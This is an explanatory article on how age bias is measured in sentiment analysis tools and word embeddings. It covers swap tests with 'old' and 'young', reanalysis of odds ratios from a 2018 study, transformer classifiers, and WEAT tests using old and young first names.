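# Age bias in sentiment analysis tools and word embeddings

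## Sentiment tools, word embeddings and the meaning of age bias

Sentiment analysis tools are computer programs that label or score text as positive, negative or neutral. Companies run them over product reviews, and political campaigns and financial traders use them to follow opinion. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, learned from large collections of text, and are a basic part of language models. Since 2017 researchers have found that many sentiment tools and embeddings treat old age less favourably than youth. In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2018), for example, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues tested 15 sentiment tools and found that sentences containing "young" were more likely to score positive than the same sentences with "old". One of their concerns was opinion research. A tool with this bias, run over public comments on Medicare (US health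 insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over), could report more hostility to the programme than the commenters expressed.

The wider social problem is ageism, a word the American psychiatrist and gerontologist Robert Butler coined in 1969 on the model of "racism" and "sexism". His definition combined negative attitudes towards old age and ageing, discriminatory practices against older people, and institutional policies that perpetuate stereotypes about them. Some writers also use the word for prejudice against the young. Most computational studies compare old with young, so they measure a gap between the two. This gap can arise because a program marks "old" down, marks "young" up, or does both.

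### How a tool scores a sentence

Sentiment analysis can mean detecting anger, joy or a writer's stance on a topic, but it most commonly means determining valence (Mohammad, 2020, *Sentiment Analysis*). Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a word or text is. People can rate it directly. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) includes sample ratings in which "courageous" has a valence of 8.0 and "heartbreak" 2.5.

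A lexicon-based tool adds up scores from a fixed word list. Suppose the list gives "friendly" +2 and "old" −1, and doesn't include the other words in "My old neighbour is friendly". The sentence scores +1. Replacing "old" with "young", which isn't on the list either, raises the score to +2. If the tool labels +1 as neutral and +2 as positive, changing only the neighbour's age changes the label from neutral to positive.

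A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, instead of using ready-made scores. In one common type, logistic regression, the program learns a weight for each word. To score a new sentence, it adds up the weights of the words and a constant, then converts the sum z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a film review whose sum is 0.833, which makes the probability that it is positive 0.70. The table shows the neighbour scored both ways, using only invented numbers.

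| | Lexicon-based tool | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "friendly" | +2 | +1.5 |
| "neighbour" | no entry | +0.1 |
| "old" | −1 | −0.8 |
| "young" | no entry | +0.3 |
| Constant | none | −0.2 |
| Sentence with "old" | +1, neutral | z = 0.6, probability 0.65, positive |
| Sentence with "young" | +2, positive | z = 1.7, probability 0.85, positive |

Here the classifier labels both sentences positive because both probabilities exceed 0.5, but the probability is a good deal lower for the sentence about the old neighbour. A study that recorded only the labels, and not the probabilities, would miss this difference.

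The −1 comes from a word list, where somebody may have entered it by hand. Mohammad describes hand-made lists of a few thousand entries ("delighted" positive, "death" negative, "furniture" neutral) and automatically generated ones that cover hundreds of thousands of words, with scores calculated from past usage. The −0.8 comes from the labelled examples and can depend on very few of them. In a 2026 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin train another simple classifier, naive Bayes, on five very short film reviews. The word "predictable" occurs in only one, which is negative. The classifier then estimates the word's probability at 2/34 in negative text and 1/29 in positive text, so a single review has made it count as evidence of a bad film. If "old" appears mostly in complaints, the same calculation will count it against any sentence that contains it, including a friendly one about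 a neighbour.

Real tools are often more complex. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) combines a rated word list with five rules for the grammar that expresses or strengthens feeling. Other tools combine a word list with a classifier. Some papers call trained classifiers "corpus-based". Researchers can also build a classifier on top of a language model or prompt a large language model for a label. With either method, "old" has no single weight to look up, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

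Neither kind of simple tool processes a sentence as a person would. Mohammad gives the example of somebody facing "another week working my tail off", which conveys frustration without an overtly negative word. It is also unclear whose feeling the score represents. A newsreader who reports a refugee crisis describes something terrible but may express no attitude. A negative score for a sentence about an older worker's dismissal may be reasonable, since dismissal is bad news at any age. Evidence of age bias therefore requires a comparison that keeps the event the same and varies the age. The swap test does this by scoring the same sentence twice with only the age word changed.

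### Words as lists of numbers

A static embedding gives each word one vector, a list of numbers that stays the same in every sentence. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings tend to have similar neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with "ongchoi", a word most English speakers do not know. Someone who sees it near "garlic", "rice" and "delicious", words that also appear near "spinach" and "chard", can guess that it is a leafy green.

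The program word2vec, from 2013, turns this kind of guess into a procedure. It first gives every word a random vector, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, and then works through a large body of text. Suppose it reaches "old" in "the frail old man sat down", with a window of two words on either side. It adjusts the numbers so that "old" moves a little closer to "the", "frail", "man" and "sat", and a little further from some words drawn at random from the vocabulary. After many such steps, words that appear near similar words have similar vectors. Two other widely used static embeddings are GloVe, which uses counts of how often words occur together across the whole text collection, and fastText, which also learns vectors for fragments of words and so can handle words absent from its training text.

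Nobody labels old age as good or bad for the program, and the procedure does not take into account what a sentence asserts. With a wide enough window, "old people are seldom lonely" moves the vectors for "old" and "lonely" closer together, just as "old people are often lonely" does. The closeness of two vectors is therefore evidence that writers use the two words in similar surroundings, but only indirect evidence of what those writers believe.

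Closeness also depends on choices unrelated to age. In one experiment, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools with a window of two words, but "Dumbledore" and other words from the Harry Potter books with a window of five. Word2vec can also produce different vectors from the same text on different runs, because its starting point and draws are random, so an age-bias figure from a single embedding includes some noise. Jurafsky and Martin recommend that anyone studying associations in a particular body of text train several embeddings on resampled documents and average the results.

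The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths multiplied together:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose that "old" has the vector (2, 1, 2) and "frail" has the vector (1, 2, 2). Their dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each vector has length 3, the square root of 4 + 1 + 4, so their cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. If "lively" has the vector (2, −2, 1), also of length 3, its cosine with "old" is 4/9, or about 0.44. In this invented space, "old" is closer to "frail" than to "lively".

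A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Frequent words tend to have longer vectors, so without dividing by the lengths they would look similar to everything. Jurafsky and Martin also calculate cosines from Wikipedia counts of how often each word occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer". "Information" has a cosine of .996 with "digital" and .018 with "cherry". Association tests on embeddings, including the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), are built from differences between such cosines.

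Static word embeddings give each word a single vector, which is awkward for research on age. "Old" has the same vector in "old man" and in "old movie", and that vector reflects every use in the training text, including old friends, old shoes and old jokes. If "old" lies near unpleasant words, its use for worn-out objects may be part of the reason. Díaz and colleagues could avoid this problem in their test sentences by leaving out phrases such as "old movie", but those uses can't be removed from a finished static embedding because they have already been merged into one vector.

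Contextual embeddings avoid merging a word's different uses into one vector. A language model such as BERT computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it, so "old" in "old man" and "old" in "old movie" receive different vectors. BERT learns to do this by predicting hidden words in ordinary text from the words on both sides. Jurafsky and Martin show a plot of BERT's vectors for "die" from many sentences, in which the verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article form separate clusters.

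Contextual embeddings are more precise, but they make associations between words harder to measure. To run an association test, researchers have to choose the sentences in which the words appear, and a word's vector changes with the sentence. Cosines are also harder to interpret because contextual vectors tend to point in nearly the same direction. Two words picked at random can have a cosine close to 1, so a high cosine for "old" and "frail" means little until the researcher corrects for this, for example by rescaling every dimension to the same mean and spread.

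### Timing people's associations

The association tests for word embeddings are modeled on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. It measures how quickly people sort items into paired categories, on the assumption that people sort faster when they already associate the paired categories with each other.

Millisecond's *Age IAT Technical Manual* describes the procedure for one version of the software. Participants practise sorting items into Young and Old, and then words into Good and Bad, using one key for the left-hand category and another for the right. In the next two blocks, of 20 and 40 trials, Young and Good share one key, and Old and Bad share the other. Participants then practise with the sides of Young and Old swapped, and complete two more test blocks in which Old is paired with Good and Young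 with Bad. Half the participants take the pairings in the opposite order.

The result is a D-score, based on the difference in response times between the two pairings. A positive score means that the person was faster when Young went with Good. Millisecond suggests reading scores above 0.15 as a slight preference, above 0.35 as moderate and from 0.65 as strong. Most people who take the age version show a preference for the young, whatever their own age. (The D-score is a separate quantity from the effect size d in a WEAT, which comes from cosines.)

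Psychologists disagree about what the test measures. Some think it measures unconscious attitudes, but people are good at predicting their own scores, which would be surprising if they were unaware of those attitudes. Others attribute part of the delay to the mental effort of switching between ways of sorting. An embedding that reproduces the human pattern therefore reproduces a set of associations, and psychologists dispute whether those associations amount to prejudice even in people.

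### What "age bias" can mean

A sentiment tool shows age bias when it scores text about older people less favourably than otherwise identical text about younger people, regardless of who wrote the text. Díaz and colleagues took their sentences from a community of older bloggers but varied only the age word, so their test measures how tools score descriptions of older people.

A tool might also score text by older people less accurately, for instance because their vocabulary differs from that of the training examples. This is a separate problem, and testing for it requires writers of known age and a correct sentiment label for each text.

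An embedding shows age bias when words for old age, or names typical of older people, lie nearer to unpleasant words than their youthful counterparts do. This bias can exist without any sentiment tool being involved. A sentiment tool can also show age bias without using an embedding, as the lexicon-based tool in the table does when it scores the old neighbour lower because of one entry in its word list.

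The same distinction separates intrinsic from extrinsic measures. Jurafsky and Martin use these terms for evaluating the quality of embeddings. An intrinsic evaluation compares the vectors with, for example, human ratings of word similarity, while an extrinsic evaluation uses them in a task and checks whether performance improves. Bias researchers have applied the same terms to measures of bias. An intrinsic measure, such as a WEAT, tests the vectors themselves, while an extrinsic measure, such as a swap test on a sentiment tool, tests what a finished system outputs or decides.

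Intrinsic measures are easy to apply because they need only the vectors and some word lists, and a single embedding may serve many systems. Their practical value depends on whether they predict how those systems behave. Jurafsky and Martin warn that an algorithm which uses both embeddings and word sentiment could worsen bias against a group, and that a hiring search which uses embeddings could rank some applicants' documents too low. A classifier built on embeddings multiplies the numbers in each vector by weights that it learns from labelled examples. The association between "old" and "frail" can affect the classifier's score if the numbers that place the two words near each other receive large weights, but it has little or no effect if those weights are close to zero.

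## Swapping "old" for "young" in sentences that sentiment tools score

In the first phase of their study, Díaz and colleagues ran a swap test on 15 sentiment tools already in use. For one kind of tool, probably five of the 15, the odds of a positive score were 66% higher for sentences with "young" than for the same sentences with "old". The paper's headline result gives this as 66% more likely, but the figure is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities. The average gap across all the tools was much smaller.

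### Sentences from older bloggers

The sentences came from a blogging community of older adults whose members wrote about politics, health and popular culture, often in connection with ageing. The researchers collected 4,151 posts and 64,283 comments written between 2004 and 2016, which contain the word "old" 86,145 times. Each researcher drew a random sample of posts and comments containing the word, and together they extracted 162 different sentences.

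They then dropped 41 of these. Some used "old" to describe things or just to state an age ("the 32-year-old"), whereas the study was about old people and ageing. Others contained "young" or another word for youth. The researchers don't explain this second exclusion, but a sentence such as "the old envy the young" would become nonsense after the swap. They also left out sentences with embedded clauses or unusual grammar, which probably made the remaining 121 easier to score than much of what people post online.

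Researchers replaced "old", "older" or "oldest" with "young", "younger" or "youngest" in each of 121 sentences. For example, "it is not old folks who should be ashamed and embarrassed" became "it is not young folks who should be ashamed and embarrassed". They ran both versions of every sentence through 15 sentiment tools, which produced 3,630 outputs.

The tools came from SentiBench, a collection of 20 sentiment programs. Díaz and colleagues left out five, four because their scores hardly varied and one because it accepted only emoticons. They converted every output to negative, neutral or positive, which hides any difference too small to change the label.

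They also sorted the tools by method and by the text used to build and check them. Nine tools were lexicon-based, two were trained classifiers and four were hybrids. Seven relied on social media text and eight on other sources, mainly film reviews, product reviews and news. The grouping by text is debatable in places. VADER is in the "other" group, although the title of Hutto and Gilbert's paper presents it as a model for social media text.

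### The pooled result

The researchers pooled all the outputs in a multinomial regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of one label against another. They compared positive and negative labels separately with neutral ones, so the model has two odds ratios for the age word.

Changing "old" to "young" multiplied the odds of a positive rather than a neutral label by about 1.66 (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 2.11). For negative rather than neutral labels, the odds ratio was 0.88, with an interval of 0.68 to 1.15, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The regression therefore shows clearly that the "old" sentences received fewer positive labels, but it does not establish that tools switched them from neutral to negative.

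A ratio of odds against neutral is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. In the group of tools to which the 1.66 belongs, the model puts the odds of positive against neutral at 0.76 for an "old" sentence, and the odds of negative against neutral at 0.70. For every 100 neutral labels there are 76 positive and 70 negative ones, so 31% of all labels are positive:

0.76 / (1 + 0.76 + 0.70) = 0.31

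With "young", the odds become 0.76 × 1.66 = 1.26 and 0.70 × 0.88 = 0.62, and the share of positive labels rises to 44%:

1.26 / (1 + 1.26 + 0.62) = 0.44

A positive label is 13 percentage points, or 42%, more likely with "young" than with "old". The share of negative labels falls from 28% to 21%. About five of those seven points would disappear even if "young" didn't change the odds of a negative label versus a neutral one, because positive labels take up more of the total.

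The model includes interaction terms, which let the effect of the age word differ between kinds of tool. The main ratio of 1.66 therefore describes only the baseline kind, lexicon-based tools from outside social media. The ratio for trained classifiers is 1.66 multiplied by an interaction term of 0.59 (interval 0.42 to 0.85). For social-media tools, the term is 0.84 (interval 0.60 to 1.18). The table gives the four results, with the shares of positive labels calculated as above.

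| Kind of tool | Number of tools | Ratio for a positive label, "young" to "old" | Positive labels with "old" | Positive labels with "young" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon-based, other text | 5 | 1.66 | 31% | 44% |
| Lexicon-based, social media | 4 | 1.39 | 18% | 24% |
| Trained classifier, other text | 3 | 0.98 | 40% | 39% |
| Trained classifier, social media | 3 | 0.82 | 24% | 20% |

The numbers of tools are inferred. The regression distinguishes only lexicon-based and corpus-based methods, and a note in the paper lists the hybrid SentiWordNet as corpus-based, so the other hybrids probably count as trained classifiers too. The last three ratios have no confidence intervals because the paper does not report the covariances needed to calculate them. The 0.82 ratio in particular may be only noise around 1.

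Weighted by the number of tools, the share of positive labels rises from about 28% with "old" to 33% with "young". This average gap of five points is still worth knowing about, since the paired sentences differ only in the age word. But the finding is much weaker than the headline suggests, and nearly all of the gap comes from the lexicon-based tools.

### The paper's own summary

Díaz and colleagues attribute the 66% to all the tools together, and repeat this in a short version of the paper from 2019. In both versions they also state that tools validated on social media data showed increased bias, but the regression does not support this. Those tools gave fewer positive labels to sentences with "old" and to sentences with "young" (ratio 0.51, interval 0.39 to 0.65), which does not show more bias against the old. The 0.84 term measures the difference in the age gap. It points towards a smaller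 gap for these tools, but its interval includes 1.

The paper's treatment of trained classifiers has a similar problem. The researchers found that these tools gave fewer neutral labels than lexicon-based ones. The odds of a positive rather than a neutral label were about 2.6 times as high, and the odds of a negative rather than a neutral label about 2.7 times as high. They call this a polarising effect and argue that it pushed "young" sentences disproportionately towards positive. But the interaction of 0.59 almost exactly cancels the advantage of "young" in these tools. The researchers also suggest that trained classifiers showed age bias because their training data came from social media, whose users are mostly younger. This may be right for particular classifiers, including one that the researchers later trained themselves, but the pooled results show almost no age gap for trained classifiers.

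There is some doubt about the intervals as well. The regression includes the age word, the method, the source of the text and the two interactions, but nothing that identifies the sentence or the individual tool. It therefore treats the 3,630 outputs as independent, although they come from 121 sentences and 15 tools. Ignoring the pairing of sentences usually makes a comparison less precise, so the age effect on these tools may be more certain than the intervals imply. Generalising to other tools is riskier than the intervals imply, because the 1.66 is probably based on only five tools.

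### Results for individual tools

The researchers also fitted a separate regression for each tool. Four of the 15 tools, three lexicon-based and one corpus-based, were significantly more likely to give a positive label when the sentence contained "young". With 15 tests at the 5% level, chance would produce about one significant result, in either direction, so four in the same direction are good evidence that some tools treat the words differently.

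For three of these four tools, the ratios were as follows:

- EmoLex, a lexicon-based tool, had odds of a positive rather than a neutral label 3.18 times as high with "young".
- SO-CAL, also lexicon-based, had a ratio of 2.56.
- SentiWordNet had a ratio of 4.12 (interval 2.39 to 7.11), but this compares positive with negative labels, because the tool gave no neutral ones. It cannot be ranked against the other two.

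With an odds ratio of 4.12, a tool that labelled half of the "old" sentences positive would label about 80% of the "young" ones positive.

Two tools were less likely to label a sentence negative when it contained "young" than when the same sentence contained "old", and one was more likely to. For Sasa, a trained classifier and one of the first two, the odds of a negative label were about 0.6 times as high with "young" as with "old".

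The other 11 tools showed no significant difference in positive labels. For a lexicon-based tool, this could be because neither "old" nor "young" is on its word list, in which case the swap cannot change the score. If one of them is on the list and the tool adds up entries, the swap changes every sentence's score by the same amount, but the label changes only where the total was already close to a cut-off. The ratio for a lexicon-based tool therefore depends on the chosen sentences and the cut-offs as well as on the list.

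A non-significant result from 121 pairs is also weak evidence that a tool has no bias. Sentiment140, for example, showed no significant gap in this phase, but Díaz and colleagues found a clear one when they trained their own classifier on its data and compared probabilities instead of labels on 169 pairs.

These separate results are more useful than the pooled ratio for choosing a tool. Age words would cause a serious problem for a researcher who ran EmoLex on the bloggers' posts. With most of the other tools, the problem would be smaller or too small for this test to detect.

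### Whether the two versions should score alike

If two versions of a sentence differ only in the age word and get different scores, the age word caused the difference. That difference is bias only if both versions should get the same score, which is debatable for some of these sentences.

In the easiest cases, the swap changes nothing that should affect the score. Díaz and colleagues report that a sentence describing an "old guy" a few feet from the tide line as the tide goes out scored less positively than the same sentence about a "young guy", though neither man is doing anything good or bad. The swap is harder with "Old age is worth waiting for", a cheerful remark about a stage of life that most readers have yet to reach. "Young age is worth waiting for" is barely English, and it makes little sense because people don't wait for youth. Sentences about "getting older" have the same problem,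 since people do not get younger.

Other swapped sentences are good English but make doubtful claims. A blogger complains of a culture that "deliberately hides and ignores older folks", and fewer people would say that about younger folks. This matters less than it might seem, because the swapped sentence is still a complaint and a sentiment tool is not supposed to check facts.

Whether two sentences should get the same score depends on what the tool is meant to measure. Mohammad distinguishes the sentiment of the writer, of the reader, and of the people mentioned in a text, and notes that most research aims at the writer's. A tool that measures the writer's sentiment should score the two complaints alike, because the writer disapproves equally in both. But if a tool is meant to predict readers' reactions, and readers mind more when a company lays off its older workers than when it lays off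 its younger ones, different scores for the two reports would be accurate.

A lower score for "old" may also be defensible on grounds of accuracy. Mohammad separates words that express valence as part of their meaning, such as "terrible", from words that merely have pleasant or unpleasant associations, such as "party" and "death". "Old" can belong only to the second class. If writers use it mostly in complaints, treating it as weak negative evidence will make a tool more accurate across a broad mix of text. The defence is much weaker for text about older people, where the association is likely to mislead. The bloggers in this study sometimes deliberately went against the usual associations. They used "Go gray!" to encourage one another to stop dyeing their hair, and a tool that gives "gray" a fixed sentiment score would misclassify the phrase.

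Swap tests are simpler with names than with age words. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, assume that changing a demographic word should have little or no effect on most language tasks. They give the example of an enthusiastic restaurant review in which the owner's name changes from Sue to Yitong, and it is hard to see why that should change the rating. But an age word describes a person, and the description is often connected to the rest of the sentence. In another of their examples, an eleven-year-old narrator has the strength to rival "most boys my age". Their rewriting program changes the age to twenty and "boys" to "men", which avoids comparing a twenty-year-old with boys, as a one-word swap would have done.

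The 2018 test has another asymmetry, because every sentence was originally about old people. All the "young" versions are artificial, and a trained classifier may react to odd phrasing as well as to age. Replacing "young" with "old" in sentences that people originally wrote about the young would have helped to separate the two effects. A third version with "middle-aged" or no age word would have helped too, and would also have indicated whether tools lower scores for "old" or raise them for "young". The paper reports no human ratings of the pairs, so it does not show how much of the gap ordinary readers would share.

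Still, odd phrasing probably doesn't explain the main result. The gap was largest in lexicon-based tools, which mostly add up scores for single words and so would score "young age" as easily as "old age". Díaz and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 558 sentences of their own, which varied gender as well as age, and report similar results.

Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, review earlier findings that template sentences written for a test are much simpler than real text, and that small rewordings which keep the meaning can change a bias result considerably. Sentences collected from people are more natural but can stop making sense when the group is swapped. The paper's example is a crowdsourced sentence that explains a stereotype by a physical feature of one ethnic group. Because the two kinds of sentence fail in different ways, the agreement between the two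 sets in the 2018 study is stronger evidence than the result from either set alone.

### Transformer classifiers

The 15 tools all predate BERT. Most later sentiment classifiers are versions of BERT or a similar transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, further trained on labelled examples. They process whole sentences, so the results for word lists may not carry over to them.

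Age has received less attention in swap tests than gender and race. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) ran a much larger test than Díaz and colleagues did that year, using 219 sentiment systems and 8,640 sentences that varied race and gender but not age. Several systems consistently gave slightly higher scores to one race or gender.

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) provide the clearest evidence on age in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*. They trained two sentiment classifiers on tweets labelled for valence, starting from RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. One classifier labelled tweets as positive or negative and was right on 90% of held-out tweets. The other also had a neutral label and was right on 73%.

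For age, they used 60 templates (20 positive, 20 neutral and 20 negative) and filled the gaps with terms for young people, adults and old people. Half the templates were general ones also used for other groups, such as "I liked that … writer" and "Being … makes life really hard". The other half were specific to age. Because each template has a known sentiment, this design can show whether a classifier makes more mistakes about one group. The bloggers' sentences could not show this without correct labels.

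For each template, the researchers averaged the probability of a positive label over the terms for each age group. They then applied the Friedman test, which ranks the three groups within every template and checks whether the ranking is more consistent than chance would produce. The p-value was 0.0486 for the two-way classifier and about 0.00000005 for the three-way one. The two-way result is weak evidence, because it is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and the paper reports eight such tests for each classifier. The three-way result would remain significant after any reasonable correction for the number of tests.

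Neither p-value indicates which group did worse. For lack of space, the paper gives no separate scores for young, adult and old, and a consistent ranking could arise because terms for adults differ from the other two. The p-values also do not measure the size of the effect, as Czarnowska and colleagues stress. In the three-way classifier, nationality had a far smaller p-value than age, yet when they measured the size of the differences, nationality was the least affected attribute and disability the most. Age terms therefore change the output of at least one transformer classifier, but the study cannot confirm that "old" lowers the score.

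Czarnowska and colleagues also warn against reporting a ratio without the scores behind it, because a ratio can make a small gap between two low scores look large. In the 2018 results, for example, a ratio of 1.39 for lexicon-based social-media tools corresponds to a rise in positive labels from 18% to 24%. Readers can't tell from the ratio alone whether the rise was six percentage points or one.

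Qian and colleagues measured how often a sentiment classifier gave a sentence a different label after they changed the gender, race or age of a person in it. With help from 524 crowdworkers, they produced 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten texts and used them to train a program to make these changes. The age categories were child, young (18 to 44), middle-aged (45 to 64), senior (65 and over) and adult of unspecified age. They then applied the program to film-review sentences that mentioned people.

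Swapping the words rarely changed the label. For two classifiers built on ordinary versions of RoBERTa, 1.0% and 2.6% of labels changed. Across all eight classifiers, some of which the researchers had trained on rewritten text to reduce bias, the share ranged from 0.5% to 3.1%. All eight figures are multiples of 0.51%, which would fit a test set of about 196 sentences, with one to six labels changed per classifier. The classifiers would then differ by at most five changed labels.

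These low figures are mildly reassuring about film reviews, where the verdict on the film usually outweighs any mention of a person's age. They are weak evidence about age in particular, because they pool changes of gender, race and age, and age made up only 14.6% of the rewrites in the program's training data. The measure also counts changes in either direction, so a classifier that always favoured the young could have the same score as one whose ratings changed at random.

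Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan (2023), in *Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Masked Language Models*, avoided both the film reviews and the pooling of directions. They gave four transformer sentiment classifiers short sentences that began "They are people who are …" or "They are people who have …". The sentences ended with one of 93 conditions that are stigmatized in the United States, including old age, or one of 29 comparison conditions, including being young. They also scored the bare sentence "They are people", which every classifier labelled neutral or positive. With this kind of baseline, which the 2018 test lacked, a negative label must come from the added words.

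The classifiers labelled 69 of the 93 stigmatised conditions negative more than half the time, compared with 3 of the 29 comparison conditions. The gap varied widely between classifiers. The share of negative labels was 65 percentage points higher for stigmatised conditions in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT trained on film reviews, and 28 points higher in SiEBERT, which was trained on 14 datasets of several kinds.

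These averages do not measure the gap between old and young, because the stigmatised list also includes lung cancer, homelessness and sex offences, and old age could score well above or below the average. The comparison is also looser than a swap test, because "old age" is a noun phrase and "young" is an adjective, so they do not fit the same gap in a sentence. Many of the other conditions are misfortunes, so labelling "They are people who have depression" negative may be fair, as it may be for a report of a dismissal.

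### Toxicity classifiers and large language models

Toxicity classifiers, which score comments for abuse so that moderators can remove them, can be tested in a similar way. A harmless sentence should not be scored as toxic because it mentions an elderly person. Kardkovács and colleagues describe an early version of this test from 2018, in which Dixon and colleagues used templates labelled toxic or non-toxic. Czarnowska and colleagues took some of their group terms from the Dixon study.

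The swap is harder to interpret when the sentence is hostile. As Qian and colleagues point out, some definitions of hate speech cover only attacks on minorities, so changing the target can correctly change the label. Whether an insult to "old people" should score the same as one to "young people" depends on whether the definition protects both groups. A toxicity result also doesn't show how a sentiment tool would score the same sentence, because a toxicity classifier could rate "old" as inoffensive while a sentiment tool rated it as unpleasant.

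Kardkovács and colleagues use large language models to write the test sentences. A user enters a type of bias, such as age, and the groups to compare, such as teenagers and elderly people. The model lists stereotypes about each group, writes sentences based on them, and makes a second version of each sentence by swapping in the other group. It then rewords the sentences with different vocabulary, grammar and content. If a sentiment classifier labels the two versions of a sentence differently, the researchers count the classifier as biased. They report that reworded sentences can expose biases that the original sentences do not, which is a good reason not to rely on a few templates.

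The method needs checking by hand. Without instructions about sentiment, the language model wrote positive sentences between 78% and 93% of the time, so the researchers had to tell it to write negative ones too. In one of their examples, it changed "Asian engineer" to "Eastern technician", although they had told it not to change words for the group. Sentences built on stereotypes cause a subtler problem. If the model writes about an elderly man baffled by a new phone and then changes the man to a teenager, the new sentence is also more surprising, and the surprise may affect the classifier's score.

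A language model can also act as the sentiment tool itself, when a user asks it to label a text. There are few results on age bias in this use. Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025), in *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, found that three models gave biased answers least often (11%) about the cluster of groups that includes old age, but the study asked the models for yes-or-no advice, such as whether to hire someone, rather than sentiment labels. Results from RoBERTa don't settle the question either, because it is far smaller than current language models and learns sentiment from labelled examples instead of following an instruction. The bloggers' 121 pairs would be a reasonable starting point for a direct test if the model scored each version in a separate conversation, since a model that saw both together could easily infer the test's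 purpose.

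## Association tests with old and young people's names

A WEAT tests for age bias in the vectors themselves, unlike a swap test. "Old" is a poor word for this because its static embedding merges all its uses. First names largely avoid the problem. "Ethel", for example, nearly always refers to a person, and many English speakers would guess that she is elderly.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) used names in this way when they introduced the WEAT in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They found a large age effect in a GloVe embedding and none in a word2vec one. Other researchers have since examined the cosines behind the GloVe result and what names indicate besides age.

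### From cosines to an effect size

A WEAT compares two sets of target words, here young names (X) and old names (Y), by how close they lie to two sets of attribute words, here pleasant words (A) and unpleasant words (B). The calculation begins with a single name. Its association s is its mean cosine similarity with the pleasant words minus its mean cosine similarity with the unpleasant words:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

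A positive value means that the name lies closer to the pleasant words. The table gives invented figures for four names.

| Name | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | Association s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiffany | .22 | .12 | .10 |
| Brad | .18 | .10 | .08 |
| Ethel | .09 | .03 | .06 |
| Edgar | .05 | .01 | .04 |

The test statistic S is the sum of the young names' associations minus the sum of the old names' associations:

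S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

In this example, the difference is (.10 + .08) − (.06 + .04) = .08. The young names are more strongly associated with the pleasant words, but almost any two pairs of names would differ by some amount.

A permutation test measures how easily chance could produce the difference. It divides the same names into two equal sets in every possible way, regardless of age, and calculates S for each division. The one-sided p-value is the share of divisions with a larger S than the division by age. There are only six ways to divide four names, too few for a useful p-value. There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 names (16! / (8! × 8!)), so a p-value of .01 means that about 129 of them produce a larger S than the division by age.

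The effect size d is the difference between the two sets' mean associations, divided by the standard deviation over all the names:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

In the invented example, the means are .09 and .05 and the standard deviation is .022, so d is .04 / .022, or about 1.8. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. That convention comes from a version of d that divides by the standard deviation within each group. A WEAT divides by the standard deviation of both groups combined, which includes the gap between their means, so its d cannot exceed 2.

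### The age test in GloVe

Caliskan and colleagues took the names and attribute words from an online version of the Implicit Association Test that Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald described in 2002.

| Set | Words |
|---|---|
| Young names | Billy, Brad, Cindy, Eric, Joey, Kristy, Michelle, Tiffany |
| Old names | Agnes, Bernice, Cecil, Edgar, Ethel, Gertrude, Mortimer, Wilbert |
| Pleasant words | friend, happy, joy, laughter, love, peace, pleasure, wonderful |
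| Unpleasant words | agony, awful, evil, failure, horrible, nasty, terrible, war |

The test used ready-made GloVe vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. The young names were more closely associated with the pleasant words than the old names were, with an effect size (d) of 1.21 and p below .01. The online test, which about 43,000 people had taken, gave an effect size of 1.42 in the same direction.

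Caliskan and colleagues warn against directly comparing the two effect sizes, although they look alike. The human figure depends on how much response times vary, and the WEAT figure on how much 16 names vary. An embedding has no test subjects and merges the writing of an unknown mixture of people, so it cannot show whether an association is common to most of them or comes from a few prolific websites. The two results still point in the same direction, which is striking because the program learned only from the words that appear near each word.

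### A different result in word2vec

In a supplement to the same paper, Caliskan and colleagues repeated all ten of their tests on word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion tokens of Google News. Nine again gave significant effects, but the age test found no significant difference in this embedding (d = −0.08, p = .57). The p-value means that 57% of the possible divisions favoured the "young" set more than the real one did. The negative d points slightly towards old names, but a reversed association is significant only when the one-sided p-value is above .95, as Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues explain in *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023).

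In the main text, Caliskan and colleagues write that they replicated every association they tested, which is true only of GloVe. They attribute the failure to the small number of names and to the names' rarity in the news text, which makes their vectors noisy. The small number can't be the whole reason, because their test of male and female names also had eight names on each side and gave d = 1.89 in the same embedding. A test with only six illness words on each side gave 1.30. Rarity is more plausible, because the male and female names were common ones such as John and Lisa.

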